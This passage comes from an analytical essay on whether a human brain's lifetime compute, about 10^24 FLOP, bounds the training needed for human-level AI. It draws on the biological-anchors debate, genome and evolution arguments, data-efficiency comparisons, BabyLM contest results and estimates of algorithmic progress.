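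Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim that Cotra's supporters were not making. Karnofsky accepted that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by the brute-force route that Cotra had costed, but he used her work to limit the range of plausible dates. He reasoned that by about 2060 developers would be able to afford training runs of almost any size that anyone had argued for, and would have had forty years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be mildly surprised if they hadn't succeeded by then, and he put the probability that they would at about 50 per cent.

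In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character speaking for Open Philanthropy makes a similar point, and Yudkowsky answers that enormous networks might not work at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network enlarged to the size of a brain would stop improving at roughly the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thought it more likely than not that something close to that design would work. Companies have since gone well past GPT-4, but they also changed their training methods, so this hasn't settled the dispute.

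Karnofsky's bound assumes little new insight but depends on very large training runs, since Cotra's medians for brain-sized networks range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The bound from the brain is much lower, at 10^24 FLOP, but it assumes that developers find an algorithm at least as good as the brain's.

Cotra's dates have held up less well than the reasoning about scale. Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors*, summarised Cotra's forecast as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. Later, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he credited Cotra with foreseeing that larger networks would keep improving, but no longer found a date in the 2050s plausible. Most estimates he saw by then fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

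Yudkowsky's objection is strong against estimates and dates, but it doesn't undermine the upper bound. We can infer little about chips from the brain's 20-watt power use, because chips don't run on the brain's chemistry. Carlsmith's figure, however, already describes a computer. Yudkowsky is also confident that a mind as capable as a human one could run on fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses.

### Could less than a lifetime's compute be enough?

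Computers already do some things better than people while using far fewer parameters than a human brain has synapses. In 2020 Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat, gained a neural network for judging positions that had about ten million parameters, while a honeybee's brain has roughly a billion synapses. Stockfish also relies on searching through millions of positions a second, which no brain can do. Chess is a single skill, though, and people play it with brains that evolved for other purposes. Stockfish shows that a general learner is an inefficient way to get a chess player, but not that a system that small could learn to be an engineer.

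Yudkowsky's case for a smaller general learner starts with how slow neurons are. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to recognise a face or catch a ball in about a hundred consecutive steps, and it compensates by using huge numbers of neurons at once. A chip can do a billion consecutive steps a second. It can imitate many slow processors by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. An algorithm that uses long chains of steps might therefore reach the same result with much less total work. Byrnes points out that some animals have circuits of perhaps thirty neurons that produce a rhythm by sending a wave of activity round and round. A programmer could replace such a circuit with a single line of code that computes a sine wave.

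When Yudkowsky wonders how far progress could go, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. A computer of that period did perhaps 10^8 operations a second, ten million times fewer than the estimate for the brain. At that rate, 10^24 operations would take about 300 million years. Yudkowsky gives no calculation showing that such a machine would be enough. Karnofsky thinks that if people build human-level AI in the coming decades, its software probably won't be even a hundred times as efficient as the brain.

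Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) argues that the brain is close to the best that conventional computing can do, so little or no improvement on it is possible. Yudkowsky had written that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the physical minimum for its computation. Cannell replies that this minimum applies to flipping a simple switch, whereas a synapse performs something closer to a multiplication, and the brain also needs energy to move signals around. He adds that chip makers are running into the same physical limits.

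Cannell makes a similar argument about software. He thinks that any sufficiently flexible learning system gains ability in proportion to its training compute, and that humans have no special algorithm. He describes the human brain as a primate brain with about ten times the learning compute. Its larger size contributes a factor of about three, a longer childhood another three, and other adjustments a little more. He estimates that a lifetime of learning takes 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. In 2023 he predicted that human-level AI would need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence far more.

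If Cannell is right about software, the lifetime figure is close to a lower bound as well as an upper one. His energy argument doesn't support that conclusion, because it concerns the joules used per operation, not the number of operations needed to learn a skill. A brain could waste no energy and still run an algorithm that needs a thousand times more operations than necessary. His software argument is relevant, but its evidence comes from brains and the networks people have built so far, so it can't rule out a better algorithm that nobody has found.

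Cannell also raises a problem for the upper bound. He estimates that a brain moves 10^23 to 10^25 bytes of data in thirty years. GPUs can do 100 to 1,000 times more arithmetic than data movement in the same time. He therefore thinks a human lifetime involves more data movement than GPT-4's training did, even though GPT-4 probably used more FLOP. If the brain's algorithm needs that much data movement, a computer with enough FLOP for a brain lifetime would still spend most of its time waiting for memory.

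### Training and running

Training and running an AI model are separate stages, but a person learns while living and working. Byrnes's ratio of about twenty between raising an engineer and a year of the engineer's work is therefore just the engineer's age. Byrnes contrasts it with Karnofsky's estimate that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for a year. Yudkowsky points out that the separation between training and running is fairly new, and that in 1999 he expected human-level AI to learn as it thought.

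A short calculation shows where such a large number comes from. Training a dense transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and running it for a year takes about 2 × N × T, where T is the number of tokens it processes in that year. The ratio of the two is:

training ÷ one year of running = 3 × D ÷ T

The size of the model cancels out of the ratio. Cannell suggests that people think at about ten tokens a second, or about 3 × 10^8 tokens a year. The ratio would then be about 10,000 for a model trained on a trillion tokens. To reach Karnofsky's ratio of 300 million, a model would have to train on 3 × 10^16 tokens, so his ratio reflects an expectation that a human-level model would need vast amounts of data.

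A person learns from much less data than a model like GPT-4. At ten tokens a second, thirty years comes to about 10 billion tokens, and Cannell thinks GPT-4 may have trained on a thousand times as many. Carl Shulman, who studies the prospects for advanced AI, attributes the difference to people dying before they can learn for as long as the size of their brains would warrant. Cannell says a developer can use the same compute to train a brain-sized model for one lifetime or a model a hundred times smaller for much longer. He puts GPT-4 in the second group and thinks it knows far more facts than any person but lacks an expert's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems.

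The ratio also affects who could build such a system. At a ratio of twenty, anyone with enough hardware to run twenty copies at human speed could train a new system from scratch in a year. At a ratio of several hundred million, only the largest developers could train one, and each could then run an enormous number of copies.

### Human-level and dangerous

The brain's bound applies to what one skilled adult can do. It sets no minimum for AI systems that could cause harm with narrower abilities. A system that only found flaws in other people's software, or only helped with one step in making a weapon, might need a small fraction of a brain's lifetime compute, just as Stockfish needs only a small fraction of a brain's computing power to win at chess.

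Exceptional ability is harder to reach. Billions of people have used about as much compute as John von Neumann did without matching his ability. A developer with an algorithm as good as the brain's might still need many attempts to produce a system that capable, or would have to understand what made von Neumann different.

No brain has ever surpassed all human experts in every field, so the brain gives no bound on the training compute needed for a system that does. Cannell expects such a system to need far more compute. But if Shulman is right that people stop learning too early, a developer could keep training a system past that point. Ten lifetimes of learning would take 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

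A developer could also make copies instead of a better system. At 10^15 FLOP/s, running a thousand copies of a skilled engineer for a year takes about 3 × 10^25 FLOP and a thousand H100s at full speed. That is thirty times the compute used to train the original, so a limit on training runs alone would miss most of the computation. A thousand identical engineers are less useful than a team of specialists, but training a copy in a new specialism for five more years would take only about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The copies might also think faster than people. Byrnes estimates that silicon is about ten million times faster than neurons, and thinks a hundredfold speed-up would be possible even if engineers divided the work among chips far less skilfully than the brain does among neurons.

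## How much of human learning evolution has already done

The estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime starts at birth, and premise 3 assumes that developers won't have to repeat what evolution did before then. Fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a trained language model to a new job, shows why this might be wrong. It takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training, so someone who saw only the fine-tuning figure would badly underestimate the compute needed to build such a model from scratch. If a newborn's brain is more like a trained model than an untrained one, 10^24 FLOP corresponds only to the fine-tuning.

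### What newborn animals can do

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

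A colt has about three hours to learn to walk. At the human brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, that is about 10^19 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-1, and a colt's brain is smaller than a person's.

Zador also explains why evolution favours inherited skill. Suppose one species performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month of learning to catch up. More of the first species' young survive that month, and they can breed sooner. Learning is worth the delay only when an animal's surroundings vary too much for inherited skills to suit them. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

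Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them. Infants still have to learn whose face is whose. Zador calls the inherited part scaffolding, and he suggests that inherited circuits may also help children learn whichever language they hear. But he considers humans an outlier, because we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. The most striking inherited skills, such as walking and hunting, appear in animals that rely on learning much less than people do.

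### How much a genome can hold

Matthew Barnett thinks the small size of the human genome largely rules out the fine-tuning objection. DNA is a sequence of base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so holds two bits:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

Much of the human genome has no known function, and the rest builds the heart and the liver as well as the brain. Matthew Barnett adds that an even smaller part differs between humans and chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single base pairs, which hold roughly 9 megabytes, and about half of those changes happened in the chimpanzee lineage.

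Zador compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. Identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10^14 synapses would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, even without recording how strong each synapse is.

| Information | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Single base pairs that differ between humans and chimpanzees | 9 megabytes |
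| Human genome | 750 megabytes |
| Largest AI models that anyone can download | 1 terabyte |
| List of the connections in a human brain | 460 terabytes |

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too big for the genome, which Zador rounds to a factor of a million. Some tiny animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 7,000 synapses, and its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. But a mammal's genome can hold only rules for growing a brain, and such rules can be very short. For example, "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size.

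Nobody, then, inherits anything like the full set of connections in an adult brain, but the genome's 750 megabytes could still hold a lot of useful content. GPT-1's 117 million parameters take up only about 230 megabytes at 16 bits each. *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Koulakov, Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues, 2022) treats innate ability in artificial networks as a compression problem. It reports compressing several standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the compressed versions could come close to a fully trained network's performance before any training of their own. Those networks were far smaller than a brain, so the result shows only that a small genome can pass on some skill.

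### A short description can be costly to find

A larger gap in Matthew Barnett's argument is that the size of the genome limits how much information evolution passed on, but not how much work went into finding it. For example, a 128-bit encryption key is 16 bytes long, but guessing it may take up to 3 × 10^38 attempts.

The comparison with chimpanzees has the same problem. If 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any given time in the six million years or so since the two lineages separated, and their brains ran at 10^15 FLOP/s, together they performed about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, roughly twenty million times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training. Early ancestors had smaller brains and the population is a guess, but no reasonable correction would bring the total close to 10^24. If selection on those lives was the only way to find the few megabytes that make us human, the genome's small size would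 not help a developer who didn't have them.

Cotra's report includes a hypothesis, which CeSIA calls the genome anchor, that bases an estimate of training compute on the size of the genome. It assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and a training process that resembles evolution. If that process had to simulate one human lifetime for each of 750 million parameters, it would take 7.5 × 10^32 FLOP. Training even a model this small can therefore take hundreds of millions of times as much compute as simulating a single lifetime.

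### The evolution anchor

Cotra also estimated the cost of the whole search, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her multiplication:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first figure is about a billion years, rounded. For the other two, Cotra used the population and computing speed of something like a nematode worm, because she thought the typical animal in that period was tiny. The total equals the compute of 10^17 human lifetimes, or about 10^14 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Cotra expected better methods to reduce the requirement to about 10^36 by 2100, which is still far out of reach. She gave the evolution anchor a probability of 10 per cent.

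Ahuja and Schmidt wrote their draft during a two-month mentorship programme in 2023, and much of it collects other people's criticisms. Several critics thought the estimate was too low because it counts only the animals' brains and not their environment. Nuño Sempere considered adding a simulated environment. Running the hardware for the video game Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation of the atmosphere at least 4 × 10^29. Both are tiny compared with 10^41, but both figures are for one fairly crude world shared by all the animals. A detailed scene for each of 10^21 worms would take far more computation than the worms' brains. One blogger counted every atom and reached 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that not every atom in every human body mattered to the evolution of intelligence, although they think the blogger's allowance of one FLOP per atom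 per second is much too low.

Ege Erdil instead estimated evolution's compute by treating the Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. He started from the Earth's yearly energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules and used Landauer's principle to find how many bits that energy could erase. He then made large deductions, for example because living things use far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum and most sunlight has no effect on evolution. He arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

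Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the thermodynamic minimum with the rate at which a human body or brain turns energy into computation, which gave 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the body and 6 × 10^40 for the brain. They prefer the lower figure as an upper bound, and they think it is still conservative because most organisms compute less efficiently than people do. I would not rely on this figure, because it is only five times lower than Cotra's and the inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 20 watts, a billion years of the Earth's energy budget would give about 2 × 10^47 FLOP, so the result depends mostly on how much of that energy one excludes.

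Another criticism is that we could only be asking this question on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. If that took unlikely luck, a developer repeating the process should expect to need more compute than evolution used on Earth. Erdil estimated the correction at up to a factor of a million, but argued that it might be unnecessary because the abilities that matter for general intelligence seem to have appeared within the last ten million years.

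### Why developers may not have to repeat the search

Few people expect anyone to use 10^41 FLOP. Cotra treats the figure as a soft upper bound because she assumes engineers can design methods at least as efficient as natural selection. Marius Hobbhahn thought evolution so inefficient that he would cut the evolution anchor's probability to 3 per cent.

Natural selection gets very little information from each life. Zador describes the reward as the number of offspring, and says selection can change the brain only indirectly, through the genome. An animal may live for years and try thousands of things, but this experience affects selection only by slightly raising or lowering its number of descendants. Gradient descent instead computes a separate correction for every parameter after each batch of text. In addition, most of evolution's 10^41 FLOP went to the lives of worm-like animals that were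 finding food and avoiding death, and only a small part of that compute could have gone towards better reasoning.

Existing AI systems are better evidence than any of these estimates. Language models start from random parameters and learn grammar, arithmetic and programming with less than 10^27 FLOP. That is much more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, but 14 orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. Developers have found a substitute for a good part of whatever evolution contributed to those skills, and it takes far less compute.

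The substitute for evolution's work is weaker for the abilities that evolution worked on longest. Zador wrote in 2019 that nobody could build a machine that could stalk prey or load a dishwasher, and he quoted Hans Moravec's view that abstract thought is a thin, recent layer over much older skills of perception and movement. Zador inferred that a machine as intelligent as a mouse would be most of the way to human intelligence, because modern humans are only a few hundred thousand years old and he saw no evidence that their brains work on any principle that mouse brains lack. If he and Moravec are right, developers may have to replace a great deal of evolution's work to build a robot, but much less to build a system that writes software or plans experiments. Many of the dangers that worry governments come from that second kind of system.

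### Learned content or a way of learning

Developers would need to replace different things depending on what evolution supplied, which might be content, such as knowledge of faces and objects, or a good learning algorithm, or both. Zador describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. Evolution adjusts the rules for building brains over generations, and learning adjusts a single brain within its lifetime. He thinks training an artificial network does what both loops do.

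He also suspects that the narrow channel between the loops, which he calls the genomic bottleneck, makes the inherited rules better. A network with too much freedom can memorise its examples and then fail on new ones. A small genome can't store a solution to every problem, so selection has to favour general rules. For instance, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, although they do different jobs. Genomes can grow much larger than ours, and one lungfish has more than forty times as much DNA as a person, so the small size may itself be useful.

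Byrnes thinks the cortex and most of the rest of the brain learn from scratch, so their output is useless until experience shapes it. He still thinks the genome supplies the learning algorithm and the large-scale wiring between regions, and that it builds the hypothalamus and brainstem. These small structures deep in the brain contain inborn drives and reflexes and steer what the rest learns. A newborn's interest in faces could then come from the brainstem, which would keep the newborn looking at faces until the cortex learned to recognize them. His view fits the evidence from infants better than it fits Zador's examples of newborn animals, though walking depends heavily on circuits outside the cortex. Neuroscientists have not settled how much of the cortex's fine structure is inborn.

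AI researchers have had a similar argument about pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the October 2025 interview *AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy noted that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, and called pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model built-in knowledge and intelligence to start from. Patel objected that evolution gives an animal an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pre-training gives a model the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pre-training provides both knowledge and intelligence, and that models might improve if researchers could remove much of the knowledge and keep the part that solves problems.

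The following month, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, whether pre-training resembles evolution or childhood. Sutskever thought it is an attempt to play both roles, and that evolution might have an advantage. He described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man still spoke well and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built in emotions as a signal of whether things are going well. He also thought emotions might be simple enough for people to map. If so, this part of the inheritance would be easy to copy.

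According to Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Sutskever argued later in the interview that evolution may explain why people see and move so well, but not why they learn mathematics or programming so quickly, since our ancestors did neither. He inferred that people may have a better learning algorithm. Dario Amodei drew the opposite lesson from the comparison. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he regards language models as blank slates in ways that humans are not, and thinks it probably doesn't matter why people learn differently.

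Sutskever's answer is more favourable to premise 3. If evolution mainly supplied a learning algorithm, developers need to discover it only once and can then use it in every later run without extra compute. The discovery might still take a lot of compute, but researchers don't have to search blindly. They found the transformer, for example, with a tiny fraction of the roughly 10^33 FLOP that an evolution-like search for a genome would take. Premise 3 then becomes part of premise 4, the claim that developers will eventually find algorithms as good as the brain's.

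If evolution also supplied a lot of content, developers have to provide that content in every training run that starts from scratch. Part of the 500-fold compute gap between Grok 4 and a human lifetime would then come from replacing what evolution supplied, and better algorithms might not close that part. A run of 10^24 FLOP might be enough only for someone who already had a trained model to start from. But the genome's size limits this content to 750 megabytes, so once anyone had found it, it would be easy to copy.

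### What people learn from other people

The lifetime figure also leaves out the computation other brains did to produce the knowledge that a skilled adult learned from parents, teachers and books. Roughly 10^11 people have ever lived. At 10^24 FLOP each, their brains performed up to 10^35 FLOP in total, although many died in childhood and most left no record of what they knew.

Culture makes a large difference to what a brain can achieve. Patel raised with Karpathy the AI researcher Quintin Pope's point that people seem to have had modern brains 60,000 years ago but took about 50,000 years to develop farming. In between, they had to build up a culture that could store knowledge and pass it on. A person of that time used as much computation in a lifetime as a modern engineer but could not have designed a bridge. The brain-based upper bound of 10^24 FLOP therefore applies to a learner who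 can draw on an existing culture.

Pope thinks AI gets this culture without having to develop it, because developers train models on what people have written down. He is largely right in terms of FLOP, since the text already exists and the training compute includes processing it. Karpathy answered "Yes and no". Models inherit human culture, but in October 2025 he saw no equivalent among models, such as a growing body of notes or books that they write for one another. That would limit how far a group of models could go beyond what people already know, but it doesn't affect whether one model could learn what a skilled adult knows.

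Text also leaves out some of what people learn from each other, because much of it is never written down. A teacher corrects a student's mistakes as they happen, and a surgeon or machinist learns by working beside someone who already has the skill. Developers can partly make up for this through distillation, in which a new model learns from an older model's answers. Distillation raises the same accounting problem as fine-tuning. A developer who used 10^24 FLOP to train a new model, with GPT-6 Astra as its teacher, would also be relying on the nearly 10^27 FLOP that OpenAI had already used.

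## How far current training is from the brain's efficiency

Premise 4 is that developers will eventually find algorithms that learn as efficiently as the brain. A learner can be efficient with data, gaining a lot of ability from each word or example, or with compute, gaining a lot from each FLOP. People learn from tens of thousands of times less text than today's AI models, but the brain's advantage in compute efficiency is much smaller. Developers could close either gap without closing the other.

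### The data gap

BabyLM is a yearly contest in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Its organisers estimate that Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind trained in 2022 on 1.4 trillion words, processed well over 10,000 words for every one a 13-year-old has heard. That implies the 13-year-old has heard under 140 million words, or at most about 11 million a year. At that rate a person hears about 200 million words by age twenty. Reading for an hour a day from the age of eight, at 250 words a minute, adds about 65 million, so a twenty-year-old has taken in roughly 300 million words.

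Newer models train on more text than Chinchilla did. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), trillions of words are now typical. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained the model underneath R1, its January 2025 system, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is 11 trillion words, or 37,000 times as many as a twenty-year-old has heard and read.

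The gap shrinks if one counts a person's own thoughts as data. At the rate of thinking Cannell gives, a person produces 10 billion tokens of thought in thirty years. R1's base model trained on about 1,500 times as many tokens.

Words are also a small part of what people take in. By a common estimate, a retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, so two eyes open for sixteen hours a day would deliver about 10^15 bytes in twenty years. That is nearly twenty times the data in the model's 14.8 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 6 × 10^13 bytes. But children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so most of that visual data can't be necessary for the abilities that language models have.

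### The compute gap

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times the brain's lifetime total of compute, while training R1 took only about four times that total, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The brain and the models also use different amounts of compute per word. The table covers the brain up to age twenty, when a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s has performed about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The last row assumes that Grok 4 trained on as much text as DeepSeek used, because xAI has not published a word count.

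| Learner | Words | FLOP | FLOP per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, birth to age 20 | 3 × 10^8 | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 1.1 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^11 |
| Grok 4 (2025), with R1's word count | 1.1 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^13 |

The brain performs about 5,000 times as much computation per word as DeepSeek used to train R1 and, on the assumption above, about 40 times as much as xAI used. Some of that computation is for seeing, moving and balancing, but even if only 1 per cent were for language, the brain would still use about 50 times as much per word as DeepSeek did.

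So people learn from little text, but they use a lot of computation to do it. The brain may be data-efficient because it does so much computation on each experience.

### Why learning from less text need not save compute

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats model size, available text, the number of passes over that text and compute as four separate resources. In the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, the token count D includes repeats, so a developer who cut the text 37,000-fold and trained on the remainder 37,000 times would save no compute.

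A developer could also use the smaller text to train a much larger network. Training a network with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse on the lower count, on a single pass through a twenty-year-old's 300 million words (about 4 × 10^8 tokens) would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. This run would use 37,000 times less text than DeepSeek did, but only about fifteen times less compute. With present methods the network would mostly memorise its text, and nobody knows how to make it learn well.

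Developers can also reduce compute without reducing the amount of training text. DeepSeek did this with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would have needed about eighteen times as much compute for the same text.

The argument about small training runs depends mainly on the compute gap. R1's training text would fit on three or four large hard drives, so even a small developer could store it. A training run that reached human ability with 10^24 FLOP and ten trillion words would stay under a compute threshold just as easily as one that used the same compute and only 300 million words. Data efficiency matters more for skills that people rarely write down and for new fields with little to read.

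### BabyLM

BabyLM, which began in 2023, is the best-known public test of how much a model can learn from a human-scale amount of text. Contestants train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a collection that includes transcripts of adults talking to young children, everyday conversation, children's books, film subtitles and the Simple English edition of Wikipedia, but contestants may use other text.

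Since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model can process in training, counting repetitions, to 1 billion in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small. They had found in 2024 that entries with more compute tended to score higher. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that repeating the text dozens or hundreds of times would be implausible for a child and would favour groups with more hardware.

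Some of the tests measure language skills. BLiMP, for example, checks whether the model gives a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Others check whether the model can keep track of what is in a box after several moves, or whether it can learn to judge if one sentence follows from another. A second group measures how closely the model resembles people, for example by checking whether readers slow down at the words the model rates as unlikely.

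The 2025 round received 32 models. The table gives the winning score on the language tasks in three tracks, next to the best score from the organisers' baseline models. In the Interaction track, a larger model could act as a teacher.

| Track (2025) | Winner | Winner's score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
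| Interaction | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |

GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, was a baseline in the Strict track and beat every entrant. It was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words. The Strict-Small winner chose which words to hide based on which were hardest for the model to predict. Training on ten times as much text raised the best baseline's score by less than six points. A fourth track, for models that learn from pictures as well as text, received one model, which scored below both baselines.

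These models learn grammar well from about as many words as a child encounters. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, some of them did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from as much text as a person gets, though not yet by methods that resemble human learning.

The models do much worse at using language. They fell short of people on the understanding tasks, and another paper at the 2025 workshop found them well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation. The organisers had hoped to test the models with instructions or a few examples in a prompt, as people do with larger models, but the models couldn't reliably learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the circuits for learning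 from a prompt form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

### BabyLM in 2026

The organisers have scheduled the workshop that closes the 2026 round for late October, so the available results are interim leaderboards. A snapshot of 8 September, which Yang and colleagues report for Strict-Small, had a top score of 42.25, and the eight best entries from other teams lay between 40.67 and 41.80. The score is an average of nine quite different measures. It is therefore not the percentage of language that a model understands, and the separate results are more informative:

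- On grammar (BLiMP), the ten leading models scored between 67 and 73, where guessing would give 50.
- On tracking objects as they move, they scored between 17 and 29. The 2025 version of this test offered five possible answers, so guessing would have given 20.
- On everyday physical common sense, they scored between 36 and 41, where guessing would give 37.5.

Models trained on more text do better on grammar. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a model trained on about 100 million words had the best score on the English BLiMP grammar test in May 2026, at 80.75 per cent.

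The top Strict-Small entry came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University that chose and ran its own experiments. Yang and colleagues give an example of what such models fail to learn: if a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model may still place the key in the drawer, because "key" and "drawer" often occur together. Nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one, so ordinary training does little to teach a model to use information from further back. Qiushi Engine therefore hid more of the nearby context during the last stage of training, while holding the model's other predictions steady. The idea is sensible, but it raised the score only slightly, from 42.02 to 42.25.

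Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, made larger gains in the new multilingual track, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese. Their entry ranked first when they submitted it, scoring 52.4 against 45.9 for the official baseline. On the tests the organisers had published in advance, joining short fragments of text, many as short as someone saying "Right", into longer passages helped most, raising the average from 39.5 to 45.8. They then had a larger model shorten each passage and translate it into the other two languages, which raised the average to 48.5.

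That larger model was Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on far more than 100 million words. The contest's word limit covers the text Qwen2.5 writes but not the text it learned from. As with distillation, results that rely on such help are weaker evidence of how well a model can learn from a human-sized amount of data.

Edman and Fraser also found that a network four times larger helped only if they restricted how much it could change while learning a new task. Without the restriction, the larger network memorised the examples and the average fell from 48.5 to 36.2. Current methods would have to overcome this problem on a vastly larger scale to train a brain-sized network on a lifetime's words.

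BabyLM does not test whether a brain's worth of compute would be enough, because the contest limits words and not FLOP, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that words are easier to count, and that by some estimates the entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child does. The GPT-BERT baseline for the Strict track has about 120 million parameters and processes about 1.6 billion tokens in training. That comes to 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, or about twenty minutes on an H100 at full speed. A ten-year-old's brain has performed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 250,000 times as many.

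In 2025 Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and score in the contest's two main tracks. All the entries used a minute fraction of a child's computation, so this result doesn't show what would happen if someone used 10^23 FLOP to train on 100 million words. The contest has shown that current methods don't produce human-like ability when trained on human-sized data with very little compute, and few people expected them to.

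### What 10^24 FLOP has bought so far

Developers passed the brain-lifetime figure in 2022. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the shortcut. PaLM could explain jokes and solve a little over half of a standard set of school math word problems. GPT-4 was much better a year later but still fell short of a skilled adult, so a brain's worth of compute was not enough to match one with the algorithms of the time.

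By 2025, training at the same scale produced much more capable models. DeepSeek used less than twice PaLM's compute for R1, and reported that R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult American school mathematics competition. GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, scored 9.3 per cent. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable model that it described as close to its own o4-mini on reasoning tasks. OpenAI reported that training took 2.1 million H100-hours, which is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the chips' rated speed, or about 5 × 10^24 at a realistic utilisation.

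R1 overtook GPT-4 at mathematics and programming in less than two years, with about a fifth of the training compute. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's level in those skills must therefore have fallen at least 2.5-fold a year.

Some of the improvement may have come from sources other than better learning algorithms. Models like R1 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their ability comes from extra compute at inference. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, R1's training compute doesn't include some of the computation behind its abilities.

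### How fast the compute requirement is falling

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Peter Barnett cites recent estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. They differ so much partly because researchers have measured different things.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the lowest of these figures in 2024. They collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the training compute needed to predict standard texts with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly 3-fold reduction each year. Their uncertainty range was five to fourteen months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The estimate covers only text prediction, so it excludes gains from later training that makes a model better at reasoning or following instructions.

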